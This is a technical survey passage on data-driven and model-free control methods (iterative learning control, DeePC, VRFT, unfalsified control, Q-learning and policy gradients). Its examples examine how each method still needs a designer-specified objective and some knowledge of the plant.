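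Over 30 trials, the method reached a lower cost than norm-optimal learning with the same weights and the reference fixed at y_d. This doesn't establish that the printhead came closer to y_d, because shrinking the reference also reduces the last term. During slow parts of the movement, the output can follow r closely with little input, so the first three terms are almost zero. The sum of the other two is then smallest at r = y_d × W/(W + W_r), which is half of y_d when the weights are equal. A designer who wants the printhead to travel the full distance needs W_r to be much smaller than W. With an adjustable reference, the designer doesn't have to find a trajectory that the plant can follow, but must decide how much weight to give closeness to y_d relative to the other terms.

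### Asking for less than a full trajectory

In point-to-point learning, the designer specifies a few positions and the times for reaching them instead of a full trajectory, and sets the error weight to zero at all other times. Rogers and colleagues describe a test on a robot arm that repeated an industrial pick-and-place task. The error quickly fell to a similarly low level with each of three weights on the change in the input. The calculations used a linear model of the arm, which frequency tests had shown to be adequate.

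The designer has less to specify, provided the path between the points doesn't matter. That path depends on the plant and on the first input. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) has to go from 0 to 3 in three steps, now without a limit on the input. If the first trial uses no input, norm-optimal learning with equal input weights converges to the inputs 1, 1, 1, and the state passes through 1 and 2. If the first trial uses 3, 0, 0, the state reaches 3 in the first step and stays there. This already meets the target, so learning changes nothing. If an obstacle lies on one of these paths, the designer has to add a constraint or another point.

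*Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference with a goal state, a cost for every time step, a set of forbidden states and data from an initial successful run. Its method builds on model predictive control, which uses a plant model to calculate the best inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one and then repeats the calculation. The method also learns from earlier runs which states beyond the horizon are safe and how much cost remains from there.

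In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, a car drives from one side of a circular obstacle to the other. The cost at each step is 0.001 times the squared distance from the goal state. That state includes the car's heading, so one radian of heading error adds as much to the cost as one unit of position error. This equal weighting is a choice, even though the formula shows no weights. The total cost falls from 5.51 on the initial run to 2.88 after four iterations. The method gives the car more freedom than a fixed path would, but the designer has to supply a full cost function and a plant model. Hashimoto and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

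Suresh and Atkeson (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, replace most of the trajectory with a single moment, when the rope strikes itself. Their robot arm ties a flying knot, in which one hand flicks and twists a hanging rope so that a loop forms and the free end flips through it. They recorded one human demonstration, but the arm's joints couldn't reproduce the hand's motion, and direct attempts to copy it failed on the rope used in the demonstration. Learning to match the rope's motion with equal weight on every moment before the strike also failed, because it reduced early errors that mattered little and left too large an error at the strike.

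They succeeded by concentrating on the rope's shape and velocity at the strike. Smaller terms in the cost function keep the hand's follow-through close to the demonstration and limit the corrections. Suresh and Atkeson, not the algorithm, chose the strike as the moment that matters, partly because instructional videos emphasise it, and marked it by hand in the recording.

With this objective, the arm learned to tie the knot within 10 trials on each of seven ropes, which ranged from 7 to 25 mm in thickness and included a chain and surgical tubing. The learned commands succeeded in all 40 repetitions per condition. Most commands transferred to another rope after two to five more trials, but three transfers did not succeed within the 10-trial limit.

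The method uses a model of the arm and the rope, but the rope model can be crude. The method used the same 11-link model for all seven ropes. Learning still took only four trials on the demonstration rope when the model's stiffness was divided by 100, but it failed when the stiffness was divided by 1,000.

Matching the rope at the strike doesn't guarantee a knot, because the follow-through can untie it. Suresh and Atkeson therefore count a trial as successful only if the rope hangs with a knot in it at the end. They also stop the learning after the first success, since further updates can make the command worse. The update law doesn't include the knot test or the stopping rule, so the researchers have to supply both.

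## Where does the objective enter data-driven control?

Iterative learning control suits tasks that repeat, while a data-driven controller can handle references that the plant has never followed. Of the four data-driven methods below, two minimise a cost function, one follows a reference trajectory and one imitates a reference model. A designer who knows nothing about the plant can easily choose a reference model that makes the closed loop unstable.

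### A cost for the next time step

Zhongsheng Hou proposed model-free adaptive control in 1994. In the version that Hou and Jin (2008) describe in *Model-Free Adaptive Control for a Class of Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, the controller chooses the input u(k) at each time step k to minimise

J = (r(k+1) − y(k+1))² + λ(u(k) − u(k−1))².

The designer supplies both the reference r and λ, the weight on changes in the input.

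The controller can't minimise J without predicting y(k+1). In its simplest form, the method predicts that the output will change by φ times the change in the input. Substituting this into J and setting the derivative to zero gives

u(k) = u(k−1) + φ(r(k+1) − y(k))/(λ + φ²).

The controller estimates the slope φ from data. After each step, it compares the predicted change in the output with the measured one and corrects φ. One could call φ a small plant model that is valid for one step. Hou and Jin call the method model-free because it requires no knowledge of the plant's structure or order and no prior training.

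The weight λ resembles ρ in the heated room. If φ = 1 and the reference is constant, each step multiplies the error by λ/(λ + 1). The error halves at every step when λ = 1 and shrinks by only 10% when λ = 9.

λ expresses a preference, but Hou and Jin also use it to keep the input changes small enough for the linear prediction to hold. Their stability proof also requires λ to be sufficiently large compared with the plant's slopes. A designer who wants fast tracking may therefore have to accept a larger λ than they would choose for tracking alone.

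*Performance Analysis of Model-Free Adaptive Control* (2020) shows that the output lags behind a steadily rising reference, and that the lag grows with λ. With φ = 1, the lag is λ times the rise per step, so if the reference rises by 2 per step and λ = 3, the output trails by 6. The paper presents this as disagreeing with the claim that a large λ guarantees convergence. However, Hou and Jin's theorem concerns a constant set point, where this lag disappears, so both results can be true.

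The full control law also multiplies each correction by a step size. With φ = 1 and λ = 1, a step size of 0.5 gives the same controller as λ = 3 with a step size of 1. An engineer who adjusts the step size until the plant behaves well has therefore changed the objective, even though J as written stays the same. *Model-Free Adaptive Control based on Modified Full-Form-Dynamic-Linearization* (2020) makes a similar point about the tuning parameters in a more general version of the law.

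*A Continuous-Time Framework of Model-Free Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Plants* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Hou co-authored, extends the method to continuous time. It again addresses tracking problems, in which someone supplies the reference.

### Recorded trajectories in place of the model

Model predictive control predicts the plant's behaviour many steps ahead, which normally requires a good plant model. In *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018) replace that model with recorded data from the plant. Their method, DeePC, is based on Willems' fundamental lemma, a result from behavioural systems theory.

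The lemma concerns linear plants whose dynamics don't change over time. Cut a recording of inputs and outputs into all its overlapping windows of t steps. If the recorded input varied enough, every t-step trajectory the plant can produce is a weighted sum of these windows, and every weighted sum of them is a trajectory the plant can produce. In symbols, let w be the recording and let the matrix Hₜ(w) have the windows as its columns. Then

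column span of Hₜ(w) = Bₜ,

where Bₜ is the set of all possible t-step trajectories.

The plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) makes a good test. Suppose it starts at 0 and receives the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so that the recorded outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Apart from one window of zeros, the two-step windows are:

| Window | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

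Suppose the plant is at 2 and receives the inputs −1 and 0.5. The combination 0.5A − B + 2C starts at 2 and has the same inputs. Its outputs are 2 and 1, which correctly predicts what the plant will do without calculating the constants a and b.

The inputs are "varied enough" when the matrix of input windows of length t + n has full row rank, where n is the number of the plant's state variables. Full row rank means that no row is a linear combination of the others. With m inputs, this requires at least (m + 1)(t + n) − 1 samples. The example has one input, one state variable and two-step windows (t = 2), so its five samples are the minimum.

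DeePC uses windows that are long enough to cover both the recent past and the next N steps. The most recent measurements, u_ini and y_ini, fix the plant's present state. The controller then chooses the weights g, and with them the future inputs u and outputs y, to minimise

Σ (‖yₖ − rₖ‖²_Q + ‖uₖ‖²_R), subject to Hg = (u_ini, y_ini, u, y)

and to any limits on the inputs and outputs. The sum runs over the next N steps. The matrix Q says how much each output error counts, and R does the same for each input. As in ordinary model predictive control, the calculation repeats with new measurements.

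Coulson and colleagues compare this problem with the one that model predictive control solves. The recording replaces the plant model and the state estimate, but r, Q, R and the limits are the same. They prove that for a linear plant without noise, the two methods apply identical inputs. If an engineer enters an R of 0.01 instead of 100, both controllers err in the same way. *Fast-DeePC* (2026), which develops the method further, describes it as skipping identification while keeping the predictive control formulation.

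Coulson and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear quadcopter with noisy measurements. They recorded 214 samples, the minimum that the formula gives for four rotors, 12 state variables and windows of 31 steps. They weighted squared errors by 200 for each of the two horizontal positions, 300 for height, and 1 for each of the other nine states.

In 30 repetitions with different data, DeePC consistently had lower costs and fewer constraint violations than a controller that first identified a model from the data. To handle noise, Coulson and colleagues added two terms to the objective, a penalty of 30 on the size of g and one of 100,000 on mismatches with recent measurements. These penalties set how far the controller should trust its data, not how the quadcopter should fly. Model-based designers decide how far to trust the data when they fit the model.

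### A reference trajectory without a cost

Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which calculate the input from the error, its integral and its rate of change. Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, propose "intelligent" versions that also estimate everything unknown about the plant as a single number. They describe the plant by

y⁽ⁿ⁾ = F + αu,

where y⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the output. The practitioner picks the constant α so that αu and y⁽ⁿ⁾ have similar magnitudes. F contains all the rest, including disturbances. The equation holds only for a moment, so the controller keeps updating F. According to *Dynamic compensation and homeostasis* (2018), n is usually 1, sometimes 2, and in practice never 3 or more.

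Take n = 1. A simple estimate of F, which *Model-Free Control Design Procedure Applied to Lateral Vehicle Control* (2023) uses for steering cars, is the measured rate of change of the output minus α times the previous input. Let y* be the reference trajectory and e = y* − y the error. The controller applies

u = (ẏ* − F_est + Ke)/α.

Substituting this into ẏ = F + αu gives

ė = −Ke + (F_est − F).

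If the estimate is good, the error decays exponentially at rate K. *Defense against DoS and load altering attacks via model-free control* (2021) concludes that K is easy to tune, unlike the gains of an ordinary PID controller.

The designer here supplies the trajectory y* and the rate K, which together amount to a small reference model for the error. Nobody writes a cost function and the controller doesn't minimise one, so the strong version of the claim fails again. The drawback of this simplicity is that no term weighs accuracy against effort. A designer who wants to reduce the motor's effort has to try a gentler trajectory or a smaller K and check the result.

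The designer also needs some knowledge of the plant to choose α. Suppose one extra unit of input raises ẏ by b. Each update changes the input by the gap between the desired and measured rates, divided by α. With fast sampling, each update therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − b/α, and the gap shrinks only if b/α lies between 0 and 2. This means α must have the same sign as b and more than half its magnitude, so the designer needs to know the sign of b and an upper bound on its magnitude. Iterative learning control needed the same two facts about CB.

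### A reference model fitted to one recording

Campi, Lecchini and Savaresi introduced virtual reference feedback tuning (VRFT) in 2002. According to the *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning home page*, the designer states the specification as a transfer function and needs only one set of recorded data.

A transfer function writes a linear system as a ratio of polynomials in z, where multiplying a signal by z moves it one step ahead. The plant y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) becomes zy = y + u, so its transfer function is G = 1/(z − 1). The desired closed loop y(t+1) = 0.38y(t) + 0.62r(t) becomes M = 0.62/(z − 0.38). M is the reference model for the small plant in the first section, with the reference r added.

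Sala and Esparza (2005), in *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning in Restricted Complexity Controller Design*, summarise the procedure:

1. Record an input u and the resulting output y.
2. Calculate the reference that would have produced this y if the closed loop had already behaved like M. This virtual reference is M⁻¹y. Nobody ever applied it.
3. Subtract y to get the error that the controller would have seen, e = (M⁻¹ − 1)y.
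4. In that imaginary loop, the controller turned e into u. Fit a controller C that does so, by minimising the average of (u − Ce)².

If the small plant starts at 0 and receives the inputs 1 and then 0, its outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The virtual reference is 1/0.62 = 1.61 at the first step and (1 − 0.38)/0.62 = 1 at the second. Subtracting the outputs at those steps gives errors of 1.61 and 0. A controller that turns these errors into the inputs 1 and 0 has a gain of 0.62, so two inputs and three outputs were enough to find the gain that this reference model required before.

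The same steps give the ideal controller in general. Since y = Gu, the error is e = (1 − M)Gu/M, and the controller that turns it back into u is

C = M/(G(1 − M)).

Designers often want a simpler controller than this. They then filter the data so that the fit approximately minimises the difference between M and the actual closed loop, weighted by W at each frequency. The weights become important when the closed loop cannot match M exactly, as they do when a reference trajectory cannot be tracked exactly.

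### Why a sound reference model can require plant knowledge

In the formula for C, the plant's transfer function is in the denominator. That causes trouble for some plants. Take

G = (z − 1.2)/(z(z − 0.5)) and M = 0.4/(z − 0.6).

The reference model looks harmless. After a step in the reference, the output should cover 40% of the remaining distance at each time step, without overshoot. The ideal controller is

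C = 0.4z(z − 0.5)/((z − 1)(z − 1.2)).

A value of z where the denominator is zero is called a pole, and a value where the numerator is zero is called a zero. A pole at 1.2 produces a signal that grows by 20% per step. A zero at 1.2 means that an input growing at this rate has no effect on the output. The controller's pole cancels the plant's zero exactly, so the growth never appears in y. It does appear in u. When the reference steps from 0 to 1, the input is

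u(t) = 2.8 × 1.2ᵗ − 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.6ᵗ.

| Time step | Output y | Input u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 104.8 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 25,479 |

The output alone looks perfect, but every real actuator has a limit. If this one stops at 100, the output heads for −40, because a constant input eventually changes the output by −0.4 times its size. The fitting error can't be used to detect this problem either, because it is exactly zero when the data are noise-free and the controller form includes C.

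Engineers call a zero outside the unit circle, meaning one whose magnitude is greater than 1, non-minimum-phase. No stabilising controller can remove it, so the reference model has to contain it too. One that does is

M = −0.5(z − 1.2)/(z(z − 0.9)).

Now the input moves smoothly from −0.5 to −2.5. The output first drops to −0.5, becomes positive at step 5 and reaches 90% of its target at step 27, whereas the first reference model reached 90% at step 5. Replacing 0.9 by 0.95 and rescaling halves the initial drop but delays the 90% mark to step 51. The designer still has to choose between a smaller drop and a faster response, but won't realise this without knowing about the zero.

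Non-minimum-phase plants are the clearest case so far of knowledge about the plant moving from the model into the objective. A model-based designer would have the plant's non-minimum-phase zero in the plant model G. With virtual reference feedback tuning (VRFT), the designer no longer needs G but has to put the same zero into the reference model M. Gonçalves da Silva, Campestrini and Bazanella point out in *Multivariable virtual reference feedback tuning for non-minimum phase plants* that nobody can write down such an M in advance without a plant model.

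Leaving a zero out of M matters more when the objective is more ambitious. Sala and Esparza simulate a plant in which fast sampling creates a zero of magnitude 2.06. With a moderate target bandwidth of 500 radians per second, VRFT gives a stable loop even if M omits the zero, although the response is worse. At twice that bandwidth, omitting the zero makes the loop unstable with every controller up to fifth order. Including a zero in M with a rough value of 2 lets a third-order controller stabilise the plant, with an overshoot of 7%.

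Sala and Esparza concede that needing this information "appears to spoil the advantage" of the original method. They recommend raising the target speed gradually and comparing each result with the target. Before installing a new controller, they also use the recorded data to test whether it would be stable. In their simulations, this test rejected the first- and second-order controllers at the higher speed.

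A designer can also estimate the zeros from the data. *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning for non-minimum phase plants* (Campestrini, Eckhard and colleagues, 2011) calls missing zeros a very serious problem for data-based design and extends VRFT with a two-step procedure to deal with them. *Application of Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning to a non-minimum phase pilot plant* (Scheid Filho, Eckhard and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same problem and notes that the reference model will almost never have the right zeros by chance.

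Estimating the zeros means the designer doesn't need to know them beforehand, but the method loses some of its appeal. The zeros are part of the plant's transfer function, so estimating them partially identifies the plant. The designer also no longer specifies the whole closed loop, because the data now determine part of M. That seems worthwhile, since the designer had no real freedom to choose that part anyway.

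### What the methods still assume about the plant

None of the four methods works on an arbitrary plant.

| Method | What must hold for the plant | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free adaptive control | Some bounded input reaches the reference; small input changes cause only small output changes | Whether raising the input raises the output |
| Intelligent PID | F changes little between samples | The sign and rough size of the input's effect |
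| VRFT | It is linear | Delays and zeros outside the unit circle, at least roughly |
| DeePC | It is linear and controllable | An upper limit on the number of state variables |

VRFT and DeePC also need informative recordings. If an operator kept the heater at one setting all winter and the room stayed at one temperature, every window in the recording is the same, and no weighted sum of them shows what happens when the heater is turned up. To know how much data is enough for DeePC, the designer has to guess the number of state variables. Coulson and colleagues suggest collecting plenty, because too short a recording represents a simpler plant than the real one. They leave the consequences of that mismatch to future work.

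Several of these assumptions serve to guarantee stability. *Virtual reference feedback tuning for linear discrete time systems* adds robust stability guarantees to VRFT, still for linear plants. For nonlinear plants, Bold, Schimperna and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*, analyse a predictive controller that learns to predict the next output from past inputs and outputs. It is data-driven but not strictly model-free, since it estimates a plant model first. They prove that the plant converges exponentially to its set point if the controller looks far enough ahead, some input can stabilise the plant exponentially, and the designer knows how many past steps determine the next output. The prediction error must also be at most a small multiple of the distance from the set point. The learned model must therefore be exact at the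 set point, which the objective specifies.

Bold and colleagues use the same kind of cost as DeePC, with positive weights on every output and every input. Their proof relies on the plant's state going to zero whenever the total cost stays finite. If the designer gave one output a weight of zero, that output could grow without adding to the cost, and the proof would fail. A designer who doesn't care about some output may still have to include it in the cost to keep the plant stable.

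## If nothing is assumed about the plant, what must the cost function guarantee?

To prove stability, Bold and colleagues needed a positive weight on every output, regardless of which outputs mattered to the designer. Unfalsified control goes further. It drops nearly every assumption about the plant, and its stability theorem depends on conditions that the cost function and the candidate controllers must meet. According to USC's literature index, *Unfalsified Control Theory*, the approach goes back to work by Safonov and Tsao in 1996 and 1997.

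### Scoring a controller that isn't running

One controller from the designer's list runs the plant, and a supervisor uses the recorded inputs u and outputs y to score every candidate, including those that aren't running.

It does this with a fictitious reference signal. For each candidate, the supervisor calculates the reference r̃ that would have led this candidate to produce exactly the recorded data. Suppose the controller is a gain, u = K(r − y). Solving for the reference gives

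r̃ = y + u/K.

Suppose the controller with gain K = 2 is running and the recorded values are y = 1 and u = 2. The true reference was then 2. For K = 0.5, the fictitious reference is 5, because 0.5 × (5 − 1) is also 2. Virtual reference tuning is similar, but it inverts the desired closed loop, while the supervisor here inverts the controller.

The cost V(K, d, τ) scores candidate K on the data d = (u, y) recorded up to time τ. A common choice is

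V(K, d, τ) = max over t ≤ τ of (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²)/(‖r̃‖² + α).

Here ‖u‖² is the integral of u² from the start to time t, and α is a positive constant. The numerator adds control effort to tracking error, and the denominator allows larger signals when the reference is larger. Because of the maximum, V can never decrease.

The data falsify a controller at cost level γ if V exceeds γ. If two controllers have costs of 5 and 2, for example, the data falsify only the first at level 3. The designer doesn't have to choose γ in advance, because the switching rule only compares costs. The rule keeps the current controller until that controller's cost exceeds the lowest cost by more than a small margin ε, and then switches to the candidate with the lowest cost. Engineers call this hysteresis switching. The margin prevents endless switching between candidates with nearly equal costs.

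### The theorem

A bounded cost is useful only if it rules out instability. The data are consistent with stability if u and y stay within some fixed multiple of the reference plus a constant. Wang and colleagues call a cost and a set of candidate controllers cost-detectable if, for any plant and any finite number of switches, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data are consistent with stability.

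Their stability theorem has three conditions:

1. The cost never decreases, and each candidate's cost stays bounded exactly when the data are consistent with a stable response to that candidate's fictitious reference. The cost above has this property. So does a version with weights on error and effort, if the weights are stable filters with stable inverses. A positive constant qualifies but zero doesn't, so a designer who doesn't care about control effort must still include it.
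2. Every candidate is stably causally left invertible. This means that the supervisor can calculate r̃ from past data alone, and that small differences in the data cause only proportionate differences in r̃.
3. At least one candidate stabilises the plant. Wang and colleagues call this feasibility. Nobody needs to know which candidate it is.

If all three hold, the switched system is stable, whatever the plant.

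The proof starts with the candidate that stabilises the plant. The recorded data are what its stable loop would have produced in response to its own fictitious reference, so its cost stays below some finite bound. The lowest cost among the candidates therefore stays below that bound too. The lowest cost must rise by more than ε between two selections of the same controller, so switching stops. *Stability and Convergence in Adaptive Systems* (Stefanovic, Wang and Safonov, 2004) gives the bound on selections of any one controller as the cost bound divided by ε. For example, a cost bound of 50 and ε = 0.1 give a limit of 500 selections per controller.

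Third, the final controller's cost is bounded, so u and y are at most a multiple of its fictitious reference plus a constant. Fourth, this controller has been running since the last switch, so its fictitious reference should match the true one from then on. Stable invertibility ensures that what happened before the switch adds only a bounded amount to the difference between the two references. Therefore u and y are also bounded relative to the true reference, as stability requires.

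The second condition is easy to violate. If a controller's inverse is unstable, a tiny measurement error makes r̃ grow without limit. Since r̃ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cost, the cost can stay finite while the loop is unstable. For linear candidates that don't change over time, Wang and colleagues prove that cost-detectability is impossible without this condition. Cheong later requires only that a bounded cost imply stability, not the converse, which allows more cost functions.

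### What the designer has exchanged

Conventional adaptive control guarantees stability by assuming that the plant resembles a model. The stability theorem for unfalsified control moves some of the assumptions from the plant to what the designer specifies. Two of its three conditions concern these specifications, and the designer can check them without testing the plant.

The strong version of the claim also holds for this method. A solar panel's power meter measures output only at the setting in use, but the supervisor has to score controllers that aren't running. The designer must therefore supply a formula for the score, and not every formula will work.

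Stefanovic and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated plant, 1/(s + 5), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. They use two candidate controllers, each with its own plant model, neither of which is close to the plant. A conventional supervisor scores each candidate by how badly its model predicts the output. The destabilising controller's model predicts better, so the supervisor selects that controller and keeps it while both scores grow rapidly. With a cost based on fictitious references, the supervisor selects the stabilising controller.

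Stefanovic and colleagues also argue that every adaptive algorithm minimises some cost, because choosing a controller from data implies a ranking of controllers. That is true in the same way as Russell's reply about machines that choose their own goals. But in their example, the ranking implied by prediction errors was one no designer would have wanted.

Feasibility still depends on the plant. Take the plant 1/(s − 1), whose output obeys ẏ = y + u. A gain K stabilises it only if K is greater than 1, so a designer who offers the candidates 0.5 and 0.8 gets no guarantee, however good the cost function is. If the input acts in the opposite direction, so that ẏ = y − u, only gains below −1 work. A long and varied list of candidates makes feasibility more likely, but the designer has to know something about the plant to know that the list is good enough. Jin, Chang and Safonov (2011), in *A Fading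 Memory Data-Driven Algorithm for Controller Switching*, say that plant models are important for drawing up the candidates. Once the candidates are chosen, the supervisor relies only on data.

Older schemes that try the candidates in a fixed order also need only feasibility. Wang and colleagues object that these schemes can take a long time to reach a good controller, especially when there are many candidates, and that the plant behaves badly in the meantime. Scoring all candidates at once is meant to avoid this.

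### When the destabilising gain has the lower cost

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, test the method on the plant 1/(s − 1) with two candidates, the stabilising gain 2 and the destabilising gain 0.5. The test starts with the gain of 2, and the reference is sin t. The supervisor can switch only every five seconds, and at the first opportunity it replaces the stabilising gain with the destabilising one.

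This follows from the amplitudes of the signals, which settle into sine waves while the gain of 2 is running. The reference and the tracking error each have an amplitude of 1 and the input has an amplitude of 2, so the cost ratio for the gain of 2 approaches (4 + 1)/1 = 5. For the gain of 0.5, r̃ has an amplitude of √10 and r̃ − y an amplitude of 4, so the ratio approaches (4 + 16)/10 = 2. If the plant starts at zero, this gain's cost stays below 3 for as long as the gain of 2 keeps running, even counting the start-up.

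With the gain of 0.5 in the loop, part of the output would grow like e^(t/2), doubling about every 1.4 seconds. That growth can't appear in data recorded under a different, stabilising controller. Dehghani and colleagues prove more generally that the cost of a destabilising candidate need not diverge if the running controller keeps the signals bounded relative to the reference. The supervisor may therefore have to connect that candidate to find out that it is dangerous.

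How long this takes depends on where the plant starts. These are their results with five seconds between switching opportunities:

| Initial state | Time with the destabilising gain | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4 |
| 2 | 10 s | 55 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

A large initial state makes the cost function penalize the wrong controller. If the output starts at 10 while the reference is zero, the gain of 2 immediately applies an input of −20. These signals are large relative to a reference near zero, so the gain of 2 gets a very high cost, which the running maximum preserves. For the gain of 0.5, the fictitious reference starts at −30, so the same signals give a much lower cost. Once the gain of 0.5 is connected, its cost has to exceed the preserved one before the supervisor removes it.

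Shortening the switching interval helps only partly. From an initial state of zero, a one-second interval leads to four switches and seven seconds with the destabilising gain, while a 0.1-second interval leads to six switches and about 2.5 seconds with that gain. Dehghani and colleagues find no bound that holds for all initial states and switching intervals, either on the number of switches or on the time with a destabilising controller.

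These results don't contradict the theorem. In every run described in detail, the supervisor eventually settles on the gain of 2, and Dehghani and colleagues warn against reading the results as instability. They add that other algorithms that assume nothing about the plant may do no better. Still, a real actuator would have hit its limit long before the control signal passed 7,000. A designer with a plant model, as in the first section, could rule out dangerous gains before running the plant, but the supervisor sometimes identifies them only by trying them.

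### Letting the cost forget

Several replies change how long old data affect the cost. Jin and colleagues multiply old data by a factor that shrinks with age. With their setting of 0.9 per time step, data from ten steps ago count about a third as much as new data. After every switch, their supervisor also raises the cost level at which it falsifies a controller, so that it soon stops rejecting stabilising controllers. The proof requires a known upper limit on the size of the reference signal.

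They repeat Dehghani and colleagues' example in discrete time. Under the original rule, the control signal peaks at about 400 and the supervisor settles after 25 seconds. Under the new rule, the peak stays below 15. But the comparison also raises the constant α in the denominator from 0.01 to 3. That change by itself makes early errors count for less, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from forgetting.

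Forgetting matters more when the plant changes. Suppose a controller works for a long time before a fault makes it destabilising. In the original cost, the denominator has accumulated the reference signal over that whole time, so u and y must become very large before the ratio rises. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, the peak after the fault grew with the length of the period before it, but with fading memory that length made little difference.

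Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants*, instead reset all costs to zero when the data show that the past no longer matters for stability. In one simulation, a robot arm's moment of inertia jumps between two values every 500 seconds, and each of two controllers stabilises the arm at only one of them. The resets keep the costs bounded, whereas without them the disturbance grows from one jump to the next.

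This extension brings back some assumptions about the plant. The plant must be linear at each moment, with one input and one output, and its parameters must stay within a bounded range, though nobody needs to know the range. At every moment, at least one candidate must suit the plant, and the plant must change either slowly or infrequently. The required interval between changes depends on the size of the disturbances, so a designer who can't bound the disturbances can't calculate the interval in advance.

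### Stability and what the user wants

The theorem guarantees that the signals eventually stay bounded relative to the reference, and it holds equally for costs that reflect very different preferences. An example is the plant 1/(s − 1) again, now with the stabilising gains 2 and 10 and the reference sin 3t. If w is the weight on squared effort relative to squared error, the steady-state cost ratio is 1 + 4w for the gain of 2 and (1 + 100w)/9 for the gain of 10. When α is large enough to keep the start-up from dominating, the gain of 10 has the lower cost if w is below 1/8, and the gain of 2 does if w is above it. Both loops are stable and the theorem's conditions allow any positive w, so the designer has to choose w, as with ρ in the heated room.

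The final controller can also perform poorly by the designer's own standards. Battistelli and colleagues simulate an unchanging plant that both candidate controllers stabilise but only one controls well. A burst of measurement noise makes the original supervisor drop the better controller, and because the supervisor's costs never decrease, it never switches back. The version with resets soon switches back to the better controller.

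For users with several objectives, *Multi-Objective Cost-Detectability in Unfalsified Adaptive Control* describes a method that keeps the objectives separate and selects a Pareto-optimal controller, meaning that no other candidate improves one objective without worsening another. There are usually several such controllers, and the method uses weights to choose among them.

Recent work gets stronger guarantees by assuming some knowledge of the plant. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the right one of N candidates within a number of steps proportional to N log² N. The result assumes that the plant is linear and that its exact model is on the designer's list.

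Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) observe in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* that earlier performance criteria were often tailored to goals such as stabilisation. Their algorithm handles a broad class of costs, which may change at every step. Over T steps with N candidate controllers, its expected total cost exceeds that of the best single candidate by at most a multiple of √(T log N), so the bound on the average excess per step halves when the run is four times as long. To get this guarantee, they assume that the designer knows the plant's dynamics and has chosen only stabilising candidates. The costs still come from outside the algorithm, which receives each one after it has acted.

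## What does the reward supply in model-free reinforcement learning?

The supervisor in unfalsified control needs a formula because it scores controllers that aren't running. Model-free reinforcement learning starts without a list of controllers and gradually builds its own control rule, called a policy. The learner needs rewards only for actions it has taken.

### Where the task enters the update

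Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. P is the plant model. The reward r and the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, define the objective.

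Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, namely the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is a step size, and the maximum is over next actions a′. The update uses the observed next state s′ where a planner would use P. For a given γ, only r specifies the task.

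Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They choose action a in state s with probability π_θ(a|s), where θ stands for adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network. The log-probability of a whole episode τ is

log p(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

Only the middle term depends on θ, so the plant's terms vanish from the gradient. If R(τ) is the episode's total reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

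∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)].

The learner runs some episodes and averages the expression in brackets. This is the REINFORCE estimator. The task enters the estimate only through R(τ), which multiplies the rest of the expression, so the higher an episode's reward, the more the update favours the actions in it.

### One log, two policies

Suppose the heated room has only two states, cold and warm. Whatever its current state, the room will be warm at the next step if the heating is on and cold if it is off. Each step that begins in a warm room earns a reward of c, each step of heating subtracts 1 for fuel, and γ = 0.5. A log contains each of the four possible transitions once. Q-learning with α = 1 goes through the log repeatedly, first with the rewards for c = 3 and then, from scratch, with the rewards for c = 1.

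| Logged transition | Reward, c = 3 | Final Q | Reward, c = 1 | Final Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, heat → warm | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cold, off → cold | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, heat → warm | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Warm, off → cold | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Heating has the higher value in both states when c = 3, and leaving the heating off has the higher value in both when c = 1. The transitions are identical, so the difference in policy comes entirely from the rewards. With c = 3, the first pass only copies the rewards into the table, and leaving the heating off still looks better. The second pass updates the entries for heating with the value of a warm room, and the policy reverses.

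### Values without a formula

Neither update differentiates the reward or evaluates it for an action that the learner didn't take. Both would run unchanged if a person typed in each reward. A designer may have a formula for the reward, but these two methods don't need one, so the strong claim fails again.

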